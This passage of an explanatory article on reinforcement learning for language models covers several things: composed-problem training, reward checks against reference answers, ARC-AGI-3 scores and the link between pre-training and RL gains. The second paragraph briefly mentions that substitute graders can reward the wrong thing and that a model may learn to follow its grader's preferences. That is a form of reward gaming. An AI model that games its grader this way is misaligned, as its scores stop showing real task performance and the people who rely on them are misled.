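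Training directly on combined problems helps models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. Training on pairs rather than single problems raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

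A program can check the answers to all these tasks, but checking an essay or medical advice this way is much harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes that even when a reference answer exists, a rule-based check usually scores a nearly correct answer no higher than a completely wrong one. The paper replaces this check with the model's own estimate of how well an answer agrees with the reference. Any such substitute can reward the wrong thing, and the o3 experiments suggest that a model may learn to follow its grader's preferences.

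### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of credit

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games that are new to them. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified both results.

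Current systems can therefore explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal, which Jang in 2017 would have counted as strong generalisation. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The same model gained almost 30 percentage points from a change of set-up, without any training. The March and November models also differed in more than their reinforcement learning, and developers could have trained on similar games during the eight months between them.

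Better pre-training could account for much of the rest. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models of different sizes that had been pre-trained on different amounts of text. Models with lower error at predicting text after pre-training performed better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. To measure what reinforcement learning contributes to an ARC-AGI-3 score, a developer would have to test a base model before and after reinforcement learning in the same set-up, then repeat the comparison with a base model that had less pre-training.
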